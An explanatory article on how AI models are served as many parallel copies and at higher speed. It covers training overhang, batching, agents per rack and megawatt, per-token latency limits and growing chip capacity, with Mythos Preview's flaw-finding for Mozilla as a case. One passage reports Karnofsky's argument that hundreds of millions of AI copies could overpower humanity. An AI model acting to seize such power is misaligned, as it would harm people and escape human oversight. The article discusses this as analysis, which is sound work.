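# Running one AI model faster and in many copies: how it works and how it changes the model's effect on society

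## What does it mean to run many copies of one AI model?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers. Producing that file takes a company months and a great deal of computing power. The company can then run the model in thousands or millions of separate sessions at once, as long as it has enough chips. Each session has its own job and the full skill of the model. Chatbot companies do this every day because they could not serve their customers otherwise. The practice has larger effects now that some models can do the work of a trained specialist. The supply of such work comes to depend on chips, electricity and permission to use the model, instead of on how many people have spent years learning the trade, as it used to.

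The search for software security flaws is a well-documented case. A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker crash it, read its data or take it over, and for a long time only a few experts could find the subtle ones. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), that changed with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. Anthropic sells the model, so its claim is weak evidence, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried the model and largely agreed. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* rated it "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers and reported that an elite researcher could have found every bug it found. By this account, the skill already existed, but anyone with the model and the chips to run it could now copy that skill.

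### Weights, copies and agents

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. Training produces them. A cluster of chips runs the model over huge quantities of text and practice tasks and keeps adjusting the weights to improve the output. Inference is running the finished model to do work. The chips take in some text, combine it with the weights in a long series of multiplications, and produce the next token. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. The chips add that token to the text and repeat the calculation for the next one. Customers usually pay by the token. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written for participants in its programme, so about 750,000 words of output cost $125.

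A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model, with its own task and its own context. The context is the text available to the model as it works, such as its instructions, the source code it is inspecting and its notes so far. Many copies can share one set of weights on the same chips, and each then needs extra memory only for its context. Longer contexts take more memory, which leaves room for fewer copies. An agent is a copy that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner.

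Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how these parts fit together in practice. Engineers built a harness, a surrounding program that passes instructions to the model and lets it run code. In the core instruction, they told the model that there was a bug in a particular part of the code and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. The model reads the code, guesses what could go wrong, writes a test, runs it and reads the result. If no test can reproduce the suspected bug, the guess is dropped. At first the engineers used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and watched the process live while tuning the instructions. Once it worked well, they ran many jobs in parallel on temporary virtual machines (computers simulated in software), gave each job one file to search, and collected the findings in a common store. They did not have to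 train the model further to go from one job to many.

An employer who wants a second human specialist has to find or train one. Training takes years, and the new specialist will have somewhat different strengths and work perhaps 2,000 hours a year, on one thing at a time. A second copy of a model is ready as soon as a new session starts. But if the weights lead one copy to overlook a certain type of flaw, the other copies will tend to overlook it too, because they share those weights. This is called correlated failure. Copies also don't learn from one another as colleagues in an office do. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so a discovery stays in one copy's context unless that copy writes it somewhere the others can read, or the developer trains the model further.

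Firefox's monthly count of security fixes gives some idea of the effect. It was 20 to 30 throughout 2025, rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and reached 423 in April. Mythos Preview found about 300 of the 423 bugs fixed that month. Mozilla credits it with 271 fixes in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41 bugs, and the remaining 111 split roughly evenly between bugs Mythos Preview found that were fixed in other releases, bugs found by other models, and bugs found by older techniques. People still had to write and review a patch for each bug, and more than 100 contributed code.

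### Three routes to a large effect, and how to count the work

Running more copies of a capable model, running each copy faster, and giving more people access to it can each give the model a large effect. Adding copies suits work that can be split into independent pieces, such as the source files of a browser. Speeding up each copy matters more when every step depends on the one before it, as in a long proof or the search for a single difficult bug. Engineers therefore distinguish serial speed, the number of tokens per second a single copy produces, from throughput, the number of tokens per second all the copies on given hardware produce together.

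Access determines who can put copies of a model to work, and on what. Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners and about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. By October 2026, security professionals could apply to a scheme with three tiers of access. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run copies. Access is only the start of diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to routine use throughout an economy. A bank may have permission to use a model for years before its staff reorganise their work around it.

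For the copies themselves, an identity gives the amount of work:

**total work = number of copies × speed × hours run × share of attempts that succeed**

Speed is measured relative to a person doing the same task, so the copies' output can be expressed in hours of human-equivalent work, meaning the time a person would need to do the same work. This counts only tasks the model can perform. Suppose that 1,000 copies search for bugs at five times a specialist's pace for 24 hours, and that half of their attempts succeed. They do 60,000 hours of specialist work, or about 30 working years, in a day. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a full year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. That figure is an estimate of the combined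 effect of the number of copies and their speed, and it doesn't separate the two.

Speed has to be measured in finished tasks, because an agent that writes ten times faster than a person gains little while it waits an hour for a program to compile. When two copies find the same bug, the second finding adds nothing, which is why Mozilla's process includes a step to remove duplicates. The success rate depends on what counts as success. In a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, described in Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*, Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical in severity. Both percentages cover only flaws the model reported, so they leave out attempts that produced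 no report.

Completing work also doesn't by itself deliver the benefit people want from it. Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 such flaws to open-source maintainers, and 75 of those had a patch by late May. It was early to judge, because the usual disclosure window is 90 days and some patches appear without an announcement. Still, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

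### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is the level at which a model can first do a consequential task well enough for people to use it for that task. The maintainers' difficulty helps explain why such a level exists, because somebody has to check each report a model produces. Suppose that a check takes one hour, a real bug is worth ten hours of a specialist's time, and the cost of running the model is negligible. The average gain per report is the share of reports that are correct, times ten hours, minus one hour, so the break-even point is 10%. Over a thousand reports, a model that is right 5% of the time wastes 500 hours, while one that is right 90% of the time gains 8,000 hours.

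So extra copies multiply a loss below the threshold and a gain above it. Mozilla experienced both. Its early trials, which used models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read through risky code, showed some promise, but false alarms made them impractical to scale. Progress came from better models and the harness, which let the agent test a suspicion before anyone had to read about it. The threshold therefore depends on the tools around a model as well as its weights.

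A model that reaches expert level adds as many hours of expert work as the available chips can run, almost at once, while a person who becomes an expert adds only their own working hours. Everyone with access to the model gets the improvement at the same time. In the identity, a modest rise in the share of successful attempts applies to every copy. Mozilla found it trivial to put a new model into its existing process, and each upgrade improved the search, the test cases and the written explanations together.

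It is harder to say when a model crossed a particular threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that counts of high and critical flaws across 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. A sudden new skill could explain this spike, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and a large rise in copies and hours could produce much of the same spike with little change in skill. The code library curl is a useful check because other AI tools had already scanned it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model clearly advanced the writing of exploits (working attacks that use a known flaw), and that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. By the arithmetic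 above, fewer false alarms matter a good deal because human checking is the expensive part.

### How the idea developed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster, from a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Bostrom's third form, quality superintelligence, can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice at any speed. Bostrom also listed the ease of duplication among the advantages of digital minds. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter on these forms, the collective route requires a task that divides into parallel parts, and it usually requires more communication than the speed route. For example, one person working at ten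 times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

One reader of the summary doubted that adding more workers achieves much. The reader argued that the world has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as in the eighteenth century but not a thousand Mozarts, and that science is similar because scientists cannot absorb most of what other scientists produce. Others replied that the easy discoveries had been made first, so the rate of great results could stay flat even if the amount of useful work was large and growing. The participants admitted that they had not settled the question, since the historical record fits both explanations.

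Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power used for training can run many copies once training ends. The amount of inference it could run is called the training overhang. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky used this estimate to argue that AI systems could overpower humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. The estimate rests on assumptions about a system that did not exist, including, for the sake of the example, that it would arrive fairly soon, around 2036. Karnofsky noted that a later date would only make the numbers larger.

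In 2023 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt made a similar forecast for an ordinary commercial model of the year 2030. His median guess was that the resources used to train the model could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed, and that the model would work about five times as fast as a person. He added that copies, unlike a crowd of people, can pool what they learn if the developer averages the lessons from many sessions into one update of the weights and applies it to every copy. He also warned against picturing the model as a sped-up human, because it would be very good at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones.

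The best-known description is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can carry out tasks of hours, days or weeks by itself. The resources used to train it could run millions of instances, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular jobs.

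Amodei restated the definition in full in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it a sequel to the first essay. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider how a national security adviser should view them. The numbers in this passage are loose, and are better read as an illustration of scale than as a measurement. In the same sentence, Amodei describes AI systems that operate hundreds of times faster than humans and gives the imagined country ten cognitive actions for every one of ours.

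In the 2024 essay, Amodei is more careful about what such a country could achieve, rejecting both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that extra intelligence would add very little. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take time. Some questions lack data, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and physical limits do not change at all. Amodei expects these factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them. For Amodei, the main open question is how fast and in what order that happens.

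## How many copies can run at once?

### The training overhang

The training overhang gives a first estimate of how many copies a developer can start with. To process one token, the chips multiply each of the model's weights by an input and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Training also requires a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how each weight should change, and this takes about four more operations per weight. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight for each token and running the model takes about two, so a developer that trained a model on one trillion tokens used enough computing power to run it on about three trillion.

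Steinhardt applied this reasoning to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020. Training it took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, and processing one token takes about 3.5 × 10^11. The computation used for training could therefore process about 900 billion tokens, three times the roughly 300 billion in the training run. Steinhardt put human thinking speed at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that speed, processing 900 billion tokens would take 1.8 billion minutes, or about 3,400 years.

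The number of copies that can run at once depends on how quickly the chips do the 3,400 years of thinking. If a training run lasts a tenth of a year, the same chips can do that thinking in another tenth of a year by running about 34,000 copies side by side.

The overhang is three times the training text, so it grows as developers train on more text. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, model size and the amount of training text should each grow with the square root of the compute used for training. Steinhardt expected training compute in 2030 to be about 33,000 times GPT-3's, which would make the overhang about 180 times larger, or 620,000 years. He multiplied this by four because GPT-3 had been too large for the amount of text it was trained on, then lowered the result to 1.8 million years, mainly to allow for a shortage of text.

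Karnofsky reached several hundred million copies by a different calculation. In a footnote to the Cold Takes post, he assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations and that running it takes 10^14 operations per second. The number of operations used for training would then run the model for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report on the computing needs of human-level AI, though Karnofsky set the figure for running at a tenth of the report's central estimate. The central estimate for running, with the same amount of training computation, would give about 30 million years. (Karnofsky points out that using the report's central estimates throughout would raise the total, because they also increase the computation needed for training.) Steinhardt thought Karnofsky's number was too high. From his own forecast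 and the square-root rule, he would have expected about 18 million years for 10^30 training operations. Under that rule, more training computation also produces a larger model, which takes more computation to run, and this explains much of the gap.

Reinforcement learning changes the factor of three. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Generating each attempt takes two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes six. The total is eight, so the same computation is enough for about four tokens of later inference for every token in the attempts. If the developer trains on only a few of the attempts, the average falls towards two operations and the ratio towards one. Dividing the total number of training operations by twice the number of parameters is safer,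 because it works for any mixture of methods.

Reinforcement learning also tends to enlarge the overhang, because the developer uses the extra computing power for practice and leaves the model the same size. Doubling the computing power used for training this way doubles the number of tokens the developer could later generate with that much computing power, whereas under the Chinchilla rule the number would rise by only about 40%. But models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each task uses more tokens.

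Developers also use chips for experiments, failed runs, producing training data and serving customers, so an overhang calculated from the final training run alone is a lower bound on what a company could run if it stopped everything else. If the final run used a fifth of the chips, the whole fleet could run five times as many copies as that run's chips alone. Fleets also grow while a model is in training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, although much of the world's AI computing power is still outside the top labs.

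### How chips serve many sessions together

Chips serving a model often spend longer fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them, and how much longer depends on the stage of the work. Counting operations leaves out this delay because it assumes that the chips can always calculate at full speed.

The first stage is prefill, in which the chips read the prompt. They can process all its tokens in parallel because the whole text is already available. For each token they save intermediate results, known as keys and values, which the model uses whenever it refers back to that token. These results make up the KV cache, which stores each copy's context in the chips' memory. Without it, the chips would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token.

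In the second stage, decoding, the chips write the answer one token at a time. For each token, they fetch the weights and the session's KV cache from memory, do a fairly small calculation, and add the new token's keys and values to the cache. Running only one session is very wasteful, because the chips move hundreds of gigabytes of weights to produce a single token and their arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

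Batching removes most of the waste. The chips fetch the weights once and use them to calculate the next token for every session in a group, or batch, so one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of 500 sessions. Each extra session still adds some arithmetic. It also adds some memory traffic, because sessions with different texts can't share their KV caches.

### A worked example: one rack of 72 chips

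Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) quantifies each of these steps. It models Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, but it uses only 32 billion of them to process each token. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Writing 1,000 tokens requires 1,000 readings, which take about 870 milliseconds.

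Suppose that each session reads a prompt of 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Over the whole job, one session adds about 0.5 milliseconds of memory traffic for its own KV cache. It also adds about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, of which 1 millisecond goes on reading the prompt and the rest on writing. The rack can do both kinds of work at the same time by starting on the next batch's prompts while memory traffic holds up the current batch. The time for a batch is then whichever of the two totals is longer:

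**time for a batch of B sessions = the larger of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds**

A single session takes about 870 milliseconds, so the rack produces about 1,150 tokens per second. With 100 sessions, the batch takes only about 50 milliseconds longer, and the rack produces nearly 109,000 tokens per second. The two totals meet at about 870 sessions, where the batch takes 1.3 seconds and the rack produces about 667,000 tokens per second. Each session is then a third slower than a session running alone, but total output is almost 600 times as high. Beyond that point the arithmetic units are fully busy, so adding sessions only divides the same output among more users.

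Real chips fall short of these speeds. Epoch AI's fuller version of the model, which includes a technique for guessing several tokens ahead, gave somewhat over 600,000 tokens per second before any correction. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a model with the same basic design. The predictions matched the tests best when Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lower the estimate for the rack to about 400,000 tokens per second. This number is an extrapolation, because the largest test runs used far fewer chips than a full rack.

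The overhang calculation can mislead by a wide margin, as the same rack shows. The rack can perform at most 720 × 10^15 operations per second. At two operations for each of the 32 billion active parameters, that would be enough for about 11 million tokens per second. In the corrected model, the rack writes 400,000 tokens per second and reads eight times as many, for a total of 3.6 million, or about a third of the theoretical number. Only one in nine of those tokens is new output. A fair comparison would show a smaller gap, because training doesn't reach the chips' top speed either. Still, an overhang in tokens should be taken as a count of tokens read and written together.

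### From one rack to the world's chips

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks' worth of GB200 chips and 21,000 of the newer GB300. Together, these Blackwell-generation chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second they could generate if they all ran only Kimi K2.6. It assumed that the slowest speed users would accept was 35 tokens per second, so dividing the totals by 35 gives the number of sessions that could run at once.

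| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, worldwide | Simultaneous sessions at 35 tokens per second | Sessions per rack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 570 million | about 11,900 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 170 million | about 3,600 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 14 million | about 300 |

The first row is typical of chat, and the other two represent coding agents at moderate and long context lengths. A rack can hold many more than 870 short sessions because operators can let each one slow down to 35 tokens per second. (How far they can go the other way, with fewer and faster copies, is the subject of the next section.)

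The number of sessions falls fortyfold between the first row and the last, although the context is only 16 times as long. Passing 16 times as many tokens through the weights takes 16 times as much work. But the work of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, rises about 256-fold, because there are 16 times as many tokens and each has on average 16 times as many earlier tokens to relate to. The weights account for most of the arithmetic when prompts are short, but attention overtakes them when prompts are very long. Output falls to about a third as the context roughly triples from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, then falls twelvefold as the context grows another fivefold to 128,000.

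The bottom row is too pessimistic for most agents, because Epoch AI didn't count reuse of the stored context. It treated each request as a single turn, so in its model the rack reads all 128,000 tokens afresh to write 1,000. A real coding agent writes a short command, waits for the result and continues with nearly the same text. If the rack has kept the KV cache, it only needs to read the new text. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis replays recorded coding sessions in a benchmark called AgentX, and in these sessions most of each request comes from the cache.

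Reuse saves arithmetic but takes up memory. In Epoch AI's model, 8,000 tokens of context fill about 280 megabytes, so 128,000 tokens fill about 4.5 gigabytes. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough for the weights and about 2,900 sessions of that length, nearly ten times the 300 in the table. The rack might not run them all at 35 tokens per second, because it has to fetch every session's cache for each round of tokens. Operators can move caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, but SemiAnalysis stresses that they need to do this efficiently.

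The same chips would run fewer copies of a larger model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their best models, but Epoch AI guessed from prices that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 and sold at 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's price per token written. The table is therefore a guide to what a good mid-sized model could do.

### Agents per megawatt

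Benchmarks on real hardware need fewer assumptions. The testing company Artificial Analysis launched one in June 2026 and describes how it works in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The company recorded AI agents fixing real problems in public code repositories, in sessions of up to 200 turns where the context can grow past 100,000 tokens. The benchmark replays many of these sessions at once on the hardware being tested. It doubles the number of simulated agents until the system becomes too slow, then searches between the last success and the first failure for the exact limit.

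Responses count as too slow in the easiest tier unless three quarters of requests get at least 20 tokens per second and 95% receive their first token within 10 seconds. The harder tiers require 60 and 180 tokens per second, with shorter waits for the first token. Operators may use the methods they use in production, including reuse of the KV cache, so the test covers what Epoch AI's model left out. The simulated agents pause after each tool call, typically for about a second, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* explains. An agent still counts as running while it waits.

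Artificial Analysis divided the number of agents by the power the chips drew to get agents per megawatt. It made this the main result at launch, reasoning that electricity increasingly limits how much AI capacity companies can build. NVIDIA reported 61,400 agents per megawatt for a rack of 72 GB300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, and 2,600 for its older H200. The per-chip figures were 57.5 agents for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200. The true gap could be smaller, because NVIDIA, which sells both products, tuned the GB300 system itself. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system and warned that it might have room to improve.

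The trade news site Forkast reported the highest figure so far, 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 rack at 20 tokens per second. That is almost 50% higher than NVIDIA's number, but the difference may only reflect a lower speed. NVIDIA listed 30 tokens per second as the easiest tier, whereas Artificial Analysis listed 20. If NVIDIA's result was for 30, multiplying agents by speed gives about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt in both cases.

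Artificial Analysis has since changed its main result. It now plots each system's total throughput against the speed each request gets, and reports throughput per megawatt, per chip and per dollar of rental cost. This throughput includes the tokens agents read, including cached ones, so it is much larger than the number of tokens they write. The power figures cover only the chips and their attached memory. Other processors, networking and cooling also use electricity, so a data centre supports fewer agents per megawatt of grid power.

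The measured results agree fairly well with Epoch AI's model. At 57.5 agents per chip, a GB300 rack runs about 4,100 agents, with prompts averaging about 27,000 tokens in the test. The model's estimate for 25,000 tokens, in the middle row of the table, is about 3,600 sessions per rack. The agreement is partly luck, because DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger than Kimi K2.6, which lowers the count, while cache reuse and a slower speed raise it. Still, two quite different methods both give a few thousand working agents per rack. At 57.5 agents per chip, the 1.5 million GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 86 million agents.

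### How fast capacity is growing

These totals are already out of date because companies keep installing more chips and each generation of chips runs agents better than the last. In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. A given amount of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

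The two rates differ because arithmetic is only one of the things that limit an agent. The usual measure of a chip is operations per second. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) introduced the index behind the 4.6-fold figure, which also accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication. Both matter a great deal for long sessions with large KV caches. NVIDIA reports even larger gains in particular cases, saying that its next system, Vera Rubin, delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack on the AgentX benchmark at 160 tokens per second per user. That is the manufacturer's best case at a high speed, and the average gain across a mixed fleet of chips is bound to be much smaller.

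Growth in raw computing power seems to have slowed a little. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In the latest year it rose 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will settle towards it too. In its May model, Epoch AI had projected that capacity for a fixed model and context length would grow 3.4-fold a year. The 4.6-fold figure is probably the better guide for agents because it gives weight to the memory and links that long sessions depend on, but it covers only one year.

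Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run at once at the end of 2027. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They calculated how many chips equivalent to a GB300 the industry could build with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They estimated tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of October 2026, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the larger number as an upper bound. Some of the chips may start work later than the forecast implies, because they need finished data centres.

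## How fast can a single copy work?

An operator can make each copy faster by running fewer of them, but only up to a limit. A model writes its tokens in sequence, so the chips can't start on the hundredth token until they have the ninety-ninth. A copy's serial speed therefore depends on how long the chips take to produce one token, and running more copies doesn't shorten that time.

### Why each token takes time

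Besides reading memory and doing arithmetic, the chips have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a paper from Epoch AI, combined these steps in a formula:

**time per token = time passing data between chips + the larger of (time reading memory) and (time on arithmetic)**

Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so a single H100 would need 42 milliseconds per token, even if it had room for all the weights.

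Splitting the weights over several chips divides the reading time. But each chip then does only part of each calculation, and the chips have to add up their partial results before the next step can begin. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four of these exchanges in each, which makes 320 exchanges per token. In the simplest version of his model, Erdil assumes that a message takes a microsecond to pass from one chip to the next, and that the number of chips in each exchange grows with the square root of the total. For a short prompt, his formula gives these times:

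| H100 chips | Reading weights (ms) | Passing data (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 160 |

The best number is 26. With more chips than that, the copy gets slower, however much the operator is willing to spend.

Real systems are slower still, because starting an exchange takes about 7 microseconds and starting a calculation takes about 4. Over 320 rounds, these delays add about 3.5 milliseconds per token. Erdil's fuller model includes them and gives a maximum of 152 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, even with the weights compressed to one byte each. For the V100, a chip two generations older, Erdil's model gives 105. Faster memory has a limited effect because it doesn't shorten the delays between chips.

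The rack of 72 chips described earlier has the same problem. With Epoch AI's corrections for real hardware, reading the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds and the fixed delay adds another 5, so a single session would get about 127 tokens per second instead of 1,150.

Larger models take longer per token, but the time grows more slowly than the model's size. Erdil's rule of thumb is that it grows with the square root of the number of weights. Google's best times for three sizes of its PaLM model fit this rule well: 4 milliseconds for 8 billion weights, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion.

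### Raising the limit

The simplest way to make each session faster is to use smaller batches, but this reduces total output. In Epoch AI's uncorrected model of the rack, cutting the batch from 870 sessions to 100 makes each session about 40% faster but loses five sixths of the total output. The speedup is larger for an AI model that uses only some of its weights for each token, because the chips need to fetch only the weights that at least one session in the batch is using, and a very small batch doesn't use most of them.

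Speculative decoding lets a large model produce several tokens each time its weights are read. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. Because the draft already exists, the large model can check all of its tokens in parallel, just as it reads a prompt. It accepts or rejects each token by comparing the probability it would have given that token with the probability the small model gave it. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and supplies its own token. This procedure gives the text exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone, so quality doesn't suffer.

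Suppose the small model drafts four tokens at a time, the large model accepts each with 80% probability, and the small model needs a tenth of the large model's time per token. By Erdil's formula, a round yields 2.95 tokens on average and takes 1.4 times as long as one ordinary step, so the copy runs about 2.1 times as fast. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. The technique requires extra arithmetic, because the chips also process tokens that the large model rejects. This adds almost no time while the chips are waiting for memory. In a batch large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, however, the extra work takes capacity from other sessions, and Epoch AI found that the technique no longer raises throughput.

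Chips that hold the weights in memory on the same silicon as the arithmetic units can raise the limit much further, because reading from that memory is far quicker. Groq and Cerebras both make such chips. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, so much of the data that would otherwise move between chips stays within one. Hart (2026), in *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4*, gives 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per second for Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras' newest system, more than ten times Erdil's maximum for a model of that size on H100s. Groq's system reached 3,431 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model. But this kind of memory holds much less per unit of silicon, so a large model takes up a great deal of hardware and leaves less room for the contexts of other sessions.

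### Exchanging copies for speed

In *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022), Steinhardt calculated that an operator can replace k³ copies of a model with one copy that is k² times faster.

The rule comes from the way chips divide the work. A model spends most of its time multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights. Each chip takes one square block of a grid and applies it to a batch of sessions. Suppose reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long. The operator then divides the height and width of each block, and the size of the batch, by k. Each chip now has 1/k² as many weights to read and 1/k³ as much arithmetic to do. Reading now takes longer than the arithmetic, so the step takes 1/k² as long as before, and the arithmetic units are busy for only 1/k of it. The smaller blocks require k² times as many chips, which together serve 1/k as many sessions,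 so each session ties up k³ times as many chips as before.

With k = 5, 125 copies become one copy that is 25 times faster. That copy does the work of 25 of the originals, so the operator loses four fifths of the total output. At the same ratio, a fleet of 1.8 million copies working at five times human speed would become 14,400 copies working at 125 times human speed.

Steinhardt noted that delays between chips would eventually break the rule, but left them out of his analysis. In his 2023 forecast, he still expected the rule to hold for speed-ups of 100 or more. Erdil tested this and found that the delays break the rule at much smaller speed-ups. Steinhardt had estimated 0.7 milliseconds per token, or about 1,400 tokens per second, for DeepMind's Chinchilla, which is the same size as Llama 3 70B. That speed is about six times Erdil's highest figure for Llama, even though Erdil's figure assumes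 newer chips.

Erdil's other results show that providers have little room to speed up a single copy. He estimated the speed at which providers would sensibly serve each model and the highest speed possible at any price. These were 107 and 189 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, 61 and 122 for Llama 3.1 405B, and 116 and 215 for DeepSeek-V3. The maximum was therefore only about twice the ordinary speed on H100s, whereas k = 5 would require it to be 25 times the ordinary speed. An operator who starts with huge batches and very slow copies can speed them up more, perhaps tenfold from 20 tokens per second.

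Cerebras' reported speed for Llama 3.3 70B is about 20 times the 107 tokens per second of ordinary service. That speed-up came from buying different hardware, while Steinhardt's rule is about rearranging the chips an operator already has. A developer that suddenly wanted much faster copies could not quickly convert its fleet.

### The fastest services in late 2026

In April 2023 Steinhardt measured GPT-4 at about 370 words per minute, close to his figure of 380 for human thinking. Ordinary service is now several times faster. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens per second, with a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times that speed. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI promises more than 80 tokens per second, 99% of the time, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

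The fastest service for a leading model runs on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced speeds of up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, as much as 14 times the standard speed. Only selected customers could use Ultrafast at first, but OpenAI said it would widen access as capacity grew. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reported that Ultrafast was 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, though Er writes for Cerebras. OpenAI has since extended Ultrafast to newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

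| Service | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 370 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 53 | 2,400 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast mode (promised minimum) | 80 | 3,600 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 | 5,900 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (maximum) | 750 | 33,750 | 89 |

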